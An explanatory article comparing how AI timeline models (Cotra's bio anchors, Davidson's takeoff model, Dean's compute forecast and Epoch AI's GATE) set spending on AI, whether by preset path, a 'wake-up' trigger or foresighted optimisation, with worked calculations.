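# How AI timeline models decide investment: foresight versus reinvested revenue

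## Why the arrival date depends on who pays and when

An AI timeline model is a quantitative forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, often the ability to do all the work that people now do for pay. Researchers call AI near that level transformative because they think its effect on the economy would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. Many of these models take computing power as their main input. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", an influential early example, treated computing power as the key bottleneck. This gave her something measurable to forecast, according to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step on a chip.

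Computing power costs money, so any forecast of the arrival date depends on a forecast of spending. In all the economic models, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. More effective compute lets developers train systems that do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Automating those tasks raises output and brings in revenue, and part of the proceeds goes back into chips and research.

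*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, separates three ways in which automation feeds back on itself: it attracts more investment, speeds up chip design, and speeds up work on algorithms. The last two are mostly questions of engineering. The first also depends on somebody deciding to pay, so a modeller has to write down a rule for that decision (the investment rule).

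### What a year's spending buys

Effective compute puts better chips, more chips and better algorithms on one scale. Davidson's report on his model, hosted by Coefficient Giving, gives the example of one FLOP with 2025 software doing the work of ten FLOP with 2020 software. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier studies that better algorithms halve the raw computation needed for a given performance about once a year. They concede in *GATE*, the technical paper behind Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, that the measure is crude. It leaves out data and cannot distinguish an algorithm that achieves an existing ability with less computation from one that opens up a new ability.

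The link from money to effective compute is an identity:

**effective compute bought in a year = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

Some numbers from GATE show its size. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI, costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. One dollar therefore buys a capacity of about 10^18 FLOP a year. (This price is for a few chips. A large cluster also needs cooling, power and networking, and a buyer who expands very fast pays a premium.) The model starts with yearly spending on compute of $200 billion. Compute per dollar initially grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.275 a year, and algorithmic efficiency at 0.70. Suppose that spending doubles over the year.

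| | First year | Next year | Multiple | Logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $200 billion | $400 billion | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Compute per dollar (FLOP a year) | 1.00 × 10^18 | 1.32 × 10^18 | 1.32 | 0.275 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.00 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.70 |
| Effective compute bought (FLOP a year) | 2.0 × 10^29 | 1.06 × 10^30 | 5.30 | 1.67 |

Growth modellers prefer the logarithms in the last column because they can be added, while multiples have to be multiplied. The two technical rows sum to 0.975. This is efficiency growth, usually written g, and it means that a fixed budget buys about 2.65 times as much after a year. Spending growth accounts for the remaining 0.69, about two-fifths of the total.

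Spending accounted for an even larger share of growth over the decade before Davidson's slides. According to *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, the effective compute in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year. In orders of magnitude, higher spending contributed 0.5 of that growth, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper compute 0.1. So half of the growth came from people's willingness to spend more, and no law of engineering guarantees that this will continue.

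Forecasters have found it hard to get these rates right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report that adds the length of training runs as a factor, relays a finding that both Cotra and Davidson underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. The factors also affect one another. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that better algorithms are likely to raise overall spending on compute, even though a developer then needs fewer chips for the same result. If that is right, a modeller who assumes faster algorithmic progress but leaves the spending path unchanged has probably omitted part of its effect.

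### The stock of compute, and its two uses

The world's computing capacity in a given year depends on its whole stock of chips. Each year, purchases add to that stock and wear reduces it. Erdil and colleagues set the annual loss, or depreciation rate, at 30 per cent, compared with a default of 6.5 per cent for ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. They base the figure on the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where the graphics processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The estimate comes from a single machine from the 2010s and counts only breakdowns, although Erdil and colleagues treat the rate as covering obsolescence too.

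Better chips help only the new part of the stock, while better algorithms help all of it, because an owner can run new software on old hardware. With the growth rates above, an owner who bought nothing for a year would see the physical stock shrink by about a quarter while its effective size grew by about half (in logarithms, 0.70 of software progress less 0.30 of depreciation leaves 0.40). Someone still has to fund the research behind the software, and the owner has to keep buying hardware just to hold the physical stock level.

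Owners then divide the stock between training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs it for users. Training is a fixed cost because the finished model can be copied any number of times, whereas the cost of inference recurs with every task. Each can partly replace the other. For example, a smaller model that computes for longer on each problem can match a bigger one. According to GATE's paper, each tenfold saving in training requires ten to a hundred times more inference, and this substitution works only up to a limit.

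Companies also pay for training and inference at different times, which matters more for the investment rule than the exchange rate does. A company can pay for much of its inference with what customers pay for the service, but it has to pay for training before the model exists, with money from another source.

### Where the models stop the clock

"Full automation" is the usual end point. In GATE it means that AI systems are able to do every labour task. Potlogea and Ho (2025) point out in *AI and explosive growth redux*, a discussion of the model's results, that people may still be doing many of these tasks at that point because the computation would cost too much. Davidson's slides weight tasks by their share of output in the 2022 economy, so new kinds of work that appear later do not count.

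GATE sets the end point at 10^36.5 effective FLOP of training, a figure from Cotra's report. Its largest training run at the start of 2025 was 5 × 10^25, which leaves a gap of 10.8 orders of magnitude. At the historical pace of one order of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes about eleven years. If spending stays flat and only chips and algorithms improve, the pace halves and it takes nearly twenty-two years.

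This is a rough estimate. It ignores inference, which could reduce the training compute needed, and physical limits on efficiency, which would lengthen the wait. It also assumes that research continues at the same speed when budgets stop growing, which is optimistic. The threshold is close to a guess, and the paper's range runs from 10^33 to 10^41. The same calculation over that range gives a wait of about seven to fifteen years if spending grows and about fifteen to thirty-one if it doesn't. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore affects the wait about as much as uncertainty about spending, but economics is much more useful for estimating spending.

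### Spending before the returns are visible

An investor who pays now and collects later has to compare money at different dates, and the standard method is discounting. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today, because $61 invested at 5 per cent would grow to about $100 by then. A project's net present value is its total discounted income minus its total discounted costs. A positive value means that the project earns more than investing the money elsewhere at the discount rate.

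A hypothetical project costs $100 billion today, earns nothing for five years and then earns $20 billion a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, those earnings are worth $121 billion today, so the project is worth doing. At 10 per cent they are worth $76 billion, which is less than the project costs. AI investment is unusually sensitive to the discount rate because its payoffs are distant. GATE uses 5 per cent by default, but applies it to the well-being that households get from consumption, not to a company's cash.

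There are three families of investment rule, and they would treat this project differently.

- **A preset path:** the modeller writes down in advance how much the world will spend on AI each year, often by extending a trend.
- **Foresighted optimisation:** the modeller solves for the spending that maximises value over the whole future, counting automation that has not happened yet.
- **Reinvested revenue:** spending rises and falls with the revenue that AI has earned or is about to earn.

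The approaches differ in whether anyone may spend money before the returns are visible. On a preset path, spending can come before returns, but only because the modeller set the path that way; the model includes no reason for an investor to agree to it. Under foresighted optimisation, money can be spent as far ahead of the returns as their discounted value justifies, so at a 5 per cent discount rate the $100 billion project starts at once. Under a reinvestment rule, the project's five years without income mean that it has to wait until other AI products earn enough to fund it.

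In GATE, returns on investment are delayed because larger training runs automate no additional tasks until compute passes a threshold. Past it, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks. Investors who pay for training below the threshold therefore see returns only once much larger models automate tasks. A planner with foresight invests anyway. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), describes investment coming before AI generates much value, because economic agents anticipate the returns from eventual automation. An investor who looks only at current AI revenue would see little reason to begin.

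Companies seem to spend somewhat ahead of their returns. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms had capital expenditures of $380 billion in 2025, are forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match. This counts against the strictest reinvestment rule, under which only AI revenue funds AI investment. It does not show that the firms are optimising over the whole future, because they also have large profits from older businesses and could be spending those on AI for many reasons.

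### What would be optimal and what will happen

Researchers can use a model of this kind to estimate either how much the world should spend on AI, given some goal, or how much it will spend. Much of the dispute over investment rules comes from treating estimates of what the world should spend as predictions of what it will spend.

GATE is built for the first question. Its spending path is the one a social planner would choose, meaning an imagined single decision-maker who allocates all resources to maximise the welfare of a representative household. Economists often use a planner as a shortcut to a forecast. The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, notes that if markets are sufficiently complete, they reach the same solution as the planner, except for the side effects of research. Those side effects are large here. When a firm discovers a better algorithm, rivals learn from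 it, so the firm keeps only part of the benefit and invests less than the planner would. Golub adds that research may also endanger people outside the firm, and if it does, it is no longer obvious that firms do too little of it. Erdil and colleagues think the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive, but they warn that research spillovers could bias it substantially upwards.

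Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, more than a fifth of annual world output. They compare this with the far smaller $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. In its documentation, Epoch AI calls the model's outputs conditional forecasts, which hold only if the model's assumptions do, and says they are not its own view of the future. In the announcement, it describes an earlier default result of nearly $20 trillion a year as unrealistic.

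The $25 trillion figure is wrong as a forecast of 2025, but it could still be right about how much investment would have been worthwhile, because people can fail to do what would be good for them. Potlogea and Ho cautiously take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They admit that they cannot fully explain the gap between the figure and actual investment, and that investors may see faults in the model that its builders have missed. That admission deserves more weight than they give it. When a calculation puts the best level of spending for a single year at about fifty times the Stargate commitment, an error in the calculation is at least as likely as an error by every investor at once.

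Preset paths and reinvestment rules avoid this difficulty because neither claims to describe the best use of money. They are guesses about behaviour, so spending data can provide direct evidence against them, but they don't show whether the world should spend more. An arrival date from an optimising model assumes that the world spends the optimal amount, so a reader who rejects the $25 trillion as unrealistic must also reject the date.

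## Spending paths set by trend or by a "wake-up"

Cotra's 2020 report used a preset path for spending on the largest single training run, because in her framework transformative AI arrives once one run is big enough. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) restates her best-guess rule, in which this spending doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1 per cent of American GDP, then grows at 3 per cent a year. Davidson's own guess is that spending on the largest run will be about $4 billion in 2030, which he calls in line with her projections. At her doubling time, that implies about $1 billion in 2025. He puts the cost of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, at about $10 million.

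Cotra's spending ceiling matters only very late. Davidson puts it at about 0.25 per cent of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, which is roughly $210 billion when GWP is $85 trillion. The ceiling rises slowly, and a path that starts at $1 billion in 2025 doesn't reach it until the late 2040s. Cotra's original median date was around 2050, so the doubling time determined nearly all of the spending in her forecast.

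That doubling time depended on Cotra's judgement of how much spending growth would slow. Davidson estimates that the computation in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, a logarithmic rate of 2.1 a year. If cheaper computation supplied 0.3 of that, as he assumes, spending supplied the other 1.8, so budgets grew about sixfold every year. Cotra's rate for spending was 0.28. If she had continued the 2012–2018 trend from $1 billion, spending would have reached her ceiling in about three years. She had good reason to expect a slowdown, but she could not have found its size by fitting a curve to past spending.

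### How Davidson's wake-up works

Davidson kept Cotra's framework but let spending respond to what AI can do, because he thought research spending was small relative to AI's potential value. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the research, he estimates that AI able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, by his figures, the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $20 billion on AI software research. He expects governments, technology companies and armed forces to notice this gap at some point, which he calls the wake-up.

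In the model, spending on the largest run is the product of three quantities:

**largest-run spending = GWP × share of GWP spent on compute × share of the world's compute used in the run**

Before the wake-up, the last two quantities follow recent trends. In Davidson's rough projection, spending on the largest run rises 400-fold from 2022 to 2030, a logarithmic rate of 0.75 a year. World spending on the relevant chips rises only fivefold, so most of the increase comes from one developer using a larger share of those chips. After 2030 that share stays constant until the wake-up, so the largest run grows as fast as the world's compute.

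In the simulation, investors wake up once AI has automated 6 per cent of cognitive labour, which is worth about $3 trillion a year by the conversion in Davidson's post. His written description of the trigger is looser. He thinks impressive demonstrations will probably wake people up well before AI earns the tens of trillions of dollars that would make its value impossible to miss.

After the wake-up, every kind of spending grows faster. The rates below are logarithmic, so 0.22 means a rise of about 25 per cent a year.

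| | Before the wake-up | After the wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | about 0.20 (to 2030) | 0.22 | 10% of GWP |
| Share of world compute in the largest run | rises about 80-fold by 2030, then constant | 0.75 | about 10% of world compute |
| Hardware research | about 0.05 | 0.17 | 3% of GWP |
| Software research | about 0.20 | 0.25 | not given |

World spending on compute hardly speeds up, even though the model is built around a surge of investment. Davidson argues that supply becomes the limit. When he was writing, nobody could have bought $100 billion of AI chips, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $10 billion a year. He therefore uses revenue growth at TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips), munitions output in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip plant to estimate how fast factories can expand. The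 0.22 is the average of the midpoints of three ranges he draws from these cases. He would be surprised by a rate below 0.10 or above 0.40.

The wake-up immediately concentrates compute in the largest run. Adding 0.75 to the growth rate of 0.22 gives 0.97, so spending on that run multiplies by about 2.6 each year until it takes up a tenth of the world's compute. The growth rate then drops back to 0.22. Suppose the wake-up comes in 2030, when the largest run costs $4 billion and its share of world compute can still grow tenfold. A little over three years later, the largest run would cost nearly $80 billion, compared with about $9 billion under Cotra's rule.

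The growth rate of 0.75 is one of the least well supported numbers in the model. When deriving it, Davidson guesses that the share will grow tenfold every two years, a rate of about 1.1, but his summary uses 0.75, or tenfold every three years. He calls the whole set "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

Davidson derives his ceiling on world spending from wages. Workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP, and if chips took over the work of human brains, the chips' owners might receive a similar share. He cuts this to 10 per cent to allow for other costs and for bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy. A single run could then take 1 per cent of GWP, four times Cotra's limit. He notes that the model usually reaches full automation of cognitive work before spending gets that high.

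Research spending takes longer to have an effect. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research has produced about 5.2 doublings of compute per dollar, so research spending growth of 0.17 a year would eventually improve chips at a rate of 0.88 a year. But the stock of past research is large, so its growth rate takes more than ten years to catch up with faster growth in yearly spending. He worries that this makes the model too cautious, because real investors might suddenly raise research budgets as well as grow them faster.

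### What the investors know

The wake-up is a crude form of learning from observed returns. Davidson's investors see AI doing a certain amount of valuable work, conclude that more will follow, and change their behaviour once, permanently. Real investors would revise their expectations with each new AI model.

The investors in Davidson's model don't have foresight either. They don't weigh later automation against its cost today, before or after the trigger. If they did, they might start spending long before AI automation reached 6 per cent. Davidson's own belief that AI could be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year affects spending only after the trigger.

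AI revenue does not set the budget either. The nearest thing to reinvestment is the GWP term in the equation. If automation raises world growth from 3 to 5 per cent, Davidson adds the same two points to the growth of spending on compute, taking it from 22 to 24 per cent. Because this increase depends on the income of the whole world, an AI company's sales could fall by half without changing the result, as long as AI could still do the same tasks. The model also leaves out any delay between AI becoming able to do a task cheaply and employers using it, which is when a real company would be short of income.

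### How much the spending numbers matter

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation's documentation, gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could automate all cognitive labour, and a median of 3.6 years to get there from AI that could automate 20 per cent. Both figures are conditional on full automation before 2100. The year of the wake-up varies between runs because it depends on how fast automation proceeds. Anyone can change the spending parameters in the public version of the model, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced.

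Davidson's median requirement for full automation is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the largest training run of 2022. The 400-fold rise in spending before 2030 covers about 2.6 of those twelve. Better chips and algorithms together would take about twelve years to add the same 2.6 at the rates he uses for the years before the wake-up.

Later on, the timeline depends most on how much the largest run can still increase its share of the world's chips. Davidson's best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation. If spending grows as in the table, and chips and algorithms improve at 0.25 and 0.31 a year, that increase takes about twelve years when the largest run already uses its maximum share. It takes about nine years if the share can still grow tenfold, and about six if it can grow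 a hundredfold.

These figures leave out AI's own work on chips and algorithms, which has an even larger effect. In Davidson's medium scenario, going from 20 per cent to full automation takes 14 years without that work and 5 years with it. In the fastest cases, which take under a year, his post gives a central role to developers quickly taking over a larger fraction of the world's chips. Heavy spending before the wake-up therefore slows the last stretch, because it leaves developers less room to increase their share. Davidson points out that it could also bring the wake-up forward and so shorten the total time to full automation.

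### A fixed path for 2025 to 2027

Forecasters still use fixed paths. AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research within about two years. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projects that the world's stock of AI chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, would grow 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027, and that the leading company's share of that stock would grow 1.5-fold a year. The leader's computing power would therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year, not counting improvements in algorithms.

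| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World stock (million H100 equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

Dean bases the spending path on the supply chain. Chips improve 1.35-fold a year, and production, limited by advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to memory) and fast memory, grows 1.65-fold. Spending grows only about 1.55-fold a year because each unit of computing power gets cheaper. Dean treats the production figures as an informed forecast largely independent of the scenario. The leading company's revenue and costs, which both roughly triple each year, depend much more on the scenario's rapid progress.

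So far actual spending has kept up with this path and may have overtaken it. Wachter and Wachter put spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, and give a forecast of about double that for 2026. Dean's table has $400 billion and $600 billion for those years. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the company totals include warehouses and ordinary servers, while Dean's figures cover only AI but count every buyer in the world. The comparison also spans only two years, and Dean already knew the large firms' announced budgets for 2025.

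Davidson's numbers were further off. He put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion when he wrote. Dean cites estimates that five American buyers alone spent $107 billion on AI servers in 2024. Servers include more than chips, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a rise of that size in about two years is far above anything in Davidson's table. This is partly because he modelled all the world's computing power together, without separating AI chips from the rest, which he lists as a weakness. Dean estimates that AI chips took up at most 3 per cent of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, so manufacturers could multiply AI output by shifting capacity from other products, without waiting for new plants.

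Investors also moved long before the trigger, when AI revenue was nowhere near $3 trillion a year. Davidson's remark about demonstrations described their behaviour better than the threshold in his simulation did, and it implies that they were paying for something they expected but had not yet seen. A rule that raises spending only after returns are observed has trouble reproducing this behaviour, even with a lower threshold.

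### Strengths and failures

Rules of this kind need few assumptions. Cotra's takes a starting budget, a doubling time and a ceiling, so it doesn't require estimates of investors' discount rates or the profits of companies that don't exist yet. Dean's supply-chain figures have another advantage. Because factories take years to build, orders already placed are a good guide to the next two or three years. Beyond 2027, Dean expects limits on silicon wafer production to slow the growth of chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year, so a path fitted to one bottleneck can quickly go out of date.

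The most serious omission is a budget constraint. A ceiling of 10 per cent of GWP limits total spending but leaves out who provides the money and what they give up to do so. Dean's projection for the leading company also lacks a budget constraint. If revenue and costs both triple every year, so does the difference between them, and a hypothetical shortfall of $5 billion becomes $45 billion after two years. The projection doesn't specify the terms on which someone would fund that shortfall.

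Dean's production table also wouldn't change if AI companies' revenue grew by 50 per cent a year rather than tripling as he expects, although the companies' backers would probably cancel orders. Davidson's rule has the same fault on a larger scale. If automation passed the 6 per cent trigger and then stalled at 7 per cent, the investors in his model would keep raising the share of world output they spend on compute until it reached 10 per cent.

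## How a foresighted planner chooses AI investment in GATE

Unlike Cotra's and Davidson's rules, GATE has a budget constraint. Each dollar of a year's world output that goes to chips or AI research can't go to household consumption or to ordinary buildings and machinery. A social planner decides how to divide that output. By default the planner has perfect foresight, which here means knowing in advance how much effective compute it takes to automate each task.

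### What the planner maximises

The planner looks for the path that makes this sum as large as possible:

**welfare = ∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt**

Here c is consumption per person in year t, and the sum runs indefinitely from the start of 2025. Impatience, β, is the 5 per cent discount rate on well-being. Population growth, n, is 0.25 per cent, which offsets a little of the discounting because more people will be alive to enjoy later consumption.

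The parameter η (eta) sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to a household with consumption c, so at the default η of 1.45, doubling consumption reduces the dollar's value to 37 per cent of what it was. GATE bases this default on research into how willingly households shift consumption between years. Studies of American households imply an η of about 1.7 on average. GATE uses a lower value because people in richer countries seem more willing to shift consumption, and the people in the model become very rich.

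With η above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption rises. A tenfold rise in consumption raises a household's well-being about 65 per cent of the way from today's level to that ceiling, so the planner will give up only a limited amount of consumption for further growth.

The planner will still give up a lot of consumption. Suppose automation will raise consumption tenfold in ten years' time, and the planner can bring this forward by cutting one year's consumption by $25 trillion, a little under a third of the total. By the formula above, the cut is worthwhile if it brings the rise forward by about half a year.

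### Four places to put the money

The budget constraint applies in every year:

**consumption + compute hardware + hardware research + software research + ordinary capital ≤ output**

Output starts at about $110 trillion.

| Investment | Starting point | What it adds | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute hardware | $200 billion a year | More chips | Steep cost of fast expansion; 30% yearly depreciation |
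| Hardware research | $100 billion a year | More computation per dollar, on new chips only | Weak response to money; ceiling at 100,000 times today's efficiency |
| Software research | $5 billion a year | More effective compute from every chip | Weak response to money; ceiling at 10,000 times today's efficiency |
| Ordinary capital | a stock of $450 trillion | More buildings and machinery | Mild cost of fast expansion; 6.5% yearly depreciation |

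Both kinds of research follow the same equation:

**yearly growth of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ**

The constant θ makes the equation match today's rates of progress. The exponent φ makes further progress harder as efficiency rises, and λ sets how strongly extra spending speeds up progress. A separate term slows progress as efficiency nears its ceiling.

The default λ is low, at 0.14. If the planner raised software research spending a hundredfold, from $5 billion to $500 billion a year, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would less than double, from 0.70 to 1.33 a year. The planner has trillions to spend, so it would probably still make that investment. Once algorithms are ten times as efficient as today's, the same $500 billion would yield growth of only about 0.48 a year.

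The $5 billion starting figure represents about 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. To reflect the scarcity of such people, GATE is set up so that a hundred times the money adds only about five times the research effort. But research has no adjustment cost in the model, so the planner gets all of that effort at once, whereas real laboratories would need years to find and train the people.

### The cost of expanding quickly

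Ordinary capital does have an adjustment cost:

**I_K = I_k + a × I_k² / (2K)**

I_K is what the planner pays, I_k is the new capital that results, K is the existing stock, and a is one year by default. The extra cost of adding capital quickly is quadratic, so adding twice as much in a year incurs four times the extra cost. Replacing a year's wear takes about $29 trillion of new capital and costs $30.2 trillion, so the extra cost is small. Doubling the stock in a year would take $450 trillion of new capital and cost $675 trillion.

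For AI chips the builders use a steeper formula. If x is the number of chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average price relative to that of a small order is:

**average price = [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / (8x)**

| Added in one year, as a share of the stock | Relative price of ordinary capital | Relative price of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.34 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 2.31 |
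| 100% | 1.50 | 10 |
| 200% | 2.00 | 39 |

The 2 in the chip formula is a time in years, and some evidence supports it, since chip plants take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The exponent of 4 is a judgement by GATE's developers, who reasoned that chips must be much harder to scale up than ordinary capital and so chose an exponent well above 2.

GATE's default stock of AI computing power is 10^28 FLOP a year. If that is the stock in the formula, spending $200 billion adds about 130 per cent to it in the first year. After wear the stock roughly doubles, which is close to the 2.25-fold yearly growth in Dean's forecast. Spending $12.5 trillion adds about 450 per cent. So sixty times the money buys about three and a half times the chips. (The formula probably exaggerates the premium at today's pace. At small-order prices, $200 billion would buy about sixteen times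 as much computing power as it does here.)

### When an extra dollar of chips pays

The return on chips depends on how computing power raises output, for which GATE uses a standard formula:

**output = A × (labour tasks)^0.65 × (ordinary capital)^0.35**

A is productivity from all other sources, which the model holds constant. Once AI can do a labour task, either people or digital workers can do it, where a digital worker is a running copy of an AI system. A digital worker needs about 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest. At the starting price of computation, the chips for a digital worker doing the hardest tasks cost about $1 million.

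The tasks that only people can do limit output, but partial automation still raises it a great deal. If digital workers were unlimited for 30 per cent of tasks and people moved to the other 70 per cent, output would be about 80 per cent higher than with no automation, even without new buildings or machinery. With half of all tasks automated, it would be about three times as high as with none.

The planner can now weigh a dollar of consumption against a dollar of chips. Taking the dollar from consumption in year t costs households c(t)^(−η) of well-being. Let y(s) be the extra output that the dollar's worth of chips makes possible in a later year s. The planner should keep moving dollars from consumption to chips until the two sides balance:

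**c(t)^(−η) = sum over later years s of e^(−β(s−t)) × c(s)^(−η) × y(s)**

The left side is the consumption lost now, and the right side is the discounted value of the output gained later. If the right side is larger, spending another dollar on chips is worthwhile. Each further dollar raises the premium for fast expansion, so it buys fewer chips, and y falls until the two sides are equal. The same test applies to research and ordinary capital, so at the optimum the last dollar is equally valuable in every use.

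The value of y(s) is higher if chips are cheap when the planner buys them and if better software later makes them more productive. Depreciation reduces it by 30 per cent a year. A larger stock also raises y(s) by making the next expansion cheaper, because the premium depends on the stock's proportional growth.

The remaining factor is what a unit of effective compute is worth in year s, either for running digital workers or for training. For training runs below the automation threshold, all of the value comes from later terms in the sum. Once AI can do every task that people do, a larger training run has no further value in the model, so the planner stops training.

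### Growth makes saving less attractive

Dividing both sides of the condition by c(t)^(−η) turns it into an ordinary present-value calculation, with a discount rate known as the Ramsey rule after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

**interest rate = β + η × consumption growth**

Savers need compensation for waiting (β) and for moving money from a poorer year to a richer one, where it does them less good. The table uses GATE's default values and logarithmic growth of consumption per person.

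| Consumption growth | Interest rate | Value today of $100 due in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.9% | $45 |
| 10% | 19.5% | $14 |
| 20% | 34% | $3 |

Fast growth therefore has two opposite effects on AI investment. It makes the future economy larger, which raises the payoff, but it also makes people richer by the time they receive that payoff, so they value each dollar less. After ten years of 20 per cent growth, the economy is about six times as large as after ten years of 2 per cent growth, but each dollar is worth about a fourteenth as much to people. A claim on a fixed share of the economy would lose more than half its value if people came to expect the faster growth.

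The two effects would cancel exactly if η were 1. When η is above 1, the reluctance to save is stronger. On this account, a developer who expects to earn 5 per cent of world output in 2035 should be willing to pay less for that prospect if everyone expects explosive growth.

The planner invests heavily anyway because its spending causes the growth. Investing more brings the richer economy sooner, and the gain from that is large even after discounting.

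### How the computer finds the plan

The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so a program searches for the best plan. It treats time as a series of single years and divides the range of tasks into 20 steps. For each year it chooses five shares of output (consumption and the four investments) and two shares of computing power (training and inference). Each set of shares must add up to one, which leaves five free choices a year. The program normally plans 160 years ahead, so a full plan consists of 800 numbers. It reports only the first 80 years, so that the end of the planning period has little influence on the results.

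The program starts with a guess at the 800 numbers and calculates the resulting welfare. It then works out which small changes to the numbers would raise welfare, makes them, and repeats until the improvements are negligible or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. This is gradient descent, the method developers also use to train neural networks. The program doesn't need the condition for an extra dollar of chips, but any plan that no small change can improve will satisfy that condition.

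A search of this kind can get stuck because it relies on the effects of small changes. Training below the threshold automates nothing, so a slightly larger budget can look useless even where a much larger one would raise welfare. The builders check for this by solving the problem again with a much cruder plan, which keeps the shares constant within each phase of automation. If the crude plan produces higher welfare, the main search has failed. Epoch AI still warns users of the public version about such errors and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results jump. It describes the model's quantitative predictions as "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the general patterns.

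### What the default settings produce

The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. The share was 20 per cent when Epoch AI released the model. Potlogea and Ho give the new figure without explaining the rise. Epoch AI's current documentation describes the same central loop of investment and automation.

Only part of this money goes on chips. According to the announcement, *GATE*, investment in the world's supply of computing power may exceed 10 per cent of output, about fifty times its level at the time. Much of the total comes out of conventional capital. In the model, the world saves about 27 per cent of its output, or $30 trillion a year, which is roughly what it takes to replace worn-out capital. If the planner stopped all ordinary investment for a year, the capital stock would shrink by 6.5 per cent and output by only about 2.3 per cent. The planner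 can therefore find most of the $25 trillion without cutting consumption much, by letting houses, roads and factories run down for a while, though it is hard to imagine any real economy doing this on purpose.

The world economy then grows by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call growth this fast "far too aggressive to be plausible". In their simulations, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and exceeds 30 per cent once AI has automated 50 to 70 per cent. They had expected fast growth to require much more automation. Adding investor uncertainty and research spillovers to the model reduces the first year's AI investment to about 15 per cent of output, which is still enormous.

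Growth arrives so early partly because the planner can put most of the world's chips into one training run. By default, new automation begins with a run of about 10^30.5 effective FLOP, some 60,000 times the largest run at the start of 2025. But extra inference compute can substitute for up to a 300-fold increase in training compute. The first new tasks can therefore be automated with a run of about 10^28 effective FLOP, though running them then takes a lot of compute. The default stock of AI computing power can do that much computation in a year. A planner who controls every chip can thus complete the run in a year or two, which a company with a tenth of the chips and customers to serve could not do.

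### The world's wage bill

Potlogea and Ho attribute the size of the planner's investment to the value of full automation. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation, so very large early investments could pay for themselves by bringing it about sooner. Potlogea and Ho cite Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, in which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues put annual wages at about $60 trillion and argue that even a fraction of this would justify investing trillions of dollars. Sevilla and colleagues add that full automation could make the economy grow ten or more times faster, so reaching it earlier might be worth a substantial part of world output.

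Suppose that full automation is ten years away and will be worth $50 trillion a year. Bringing it forward by a year adds one more year of that value, which is worth about $23 trillion today at the 7.9 per cent interest rate that goes with 2 per cent growth.

If half of the $25 trillion goes on chips, GATE's formula for chip prices implies that the world's stock of chips would be about 2.6 times as large after the first year as it would be with spending of $200 billion. At GATE's initial rate of efficiency growth (0.975 a year), improvements in chips and algorithms would take about one year to make up the same difference, so the extra chips give the planner a head start of about a year. Research paid for by the other half would add to it. The planner therefore spends $25 trillion on a head start worth at least $23 trillion, which helps explain why it invests so much.

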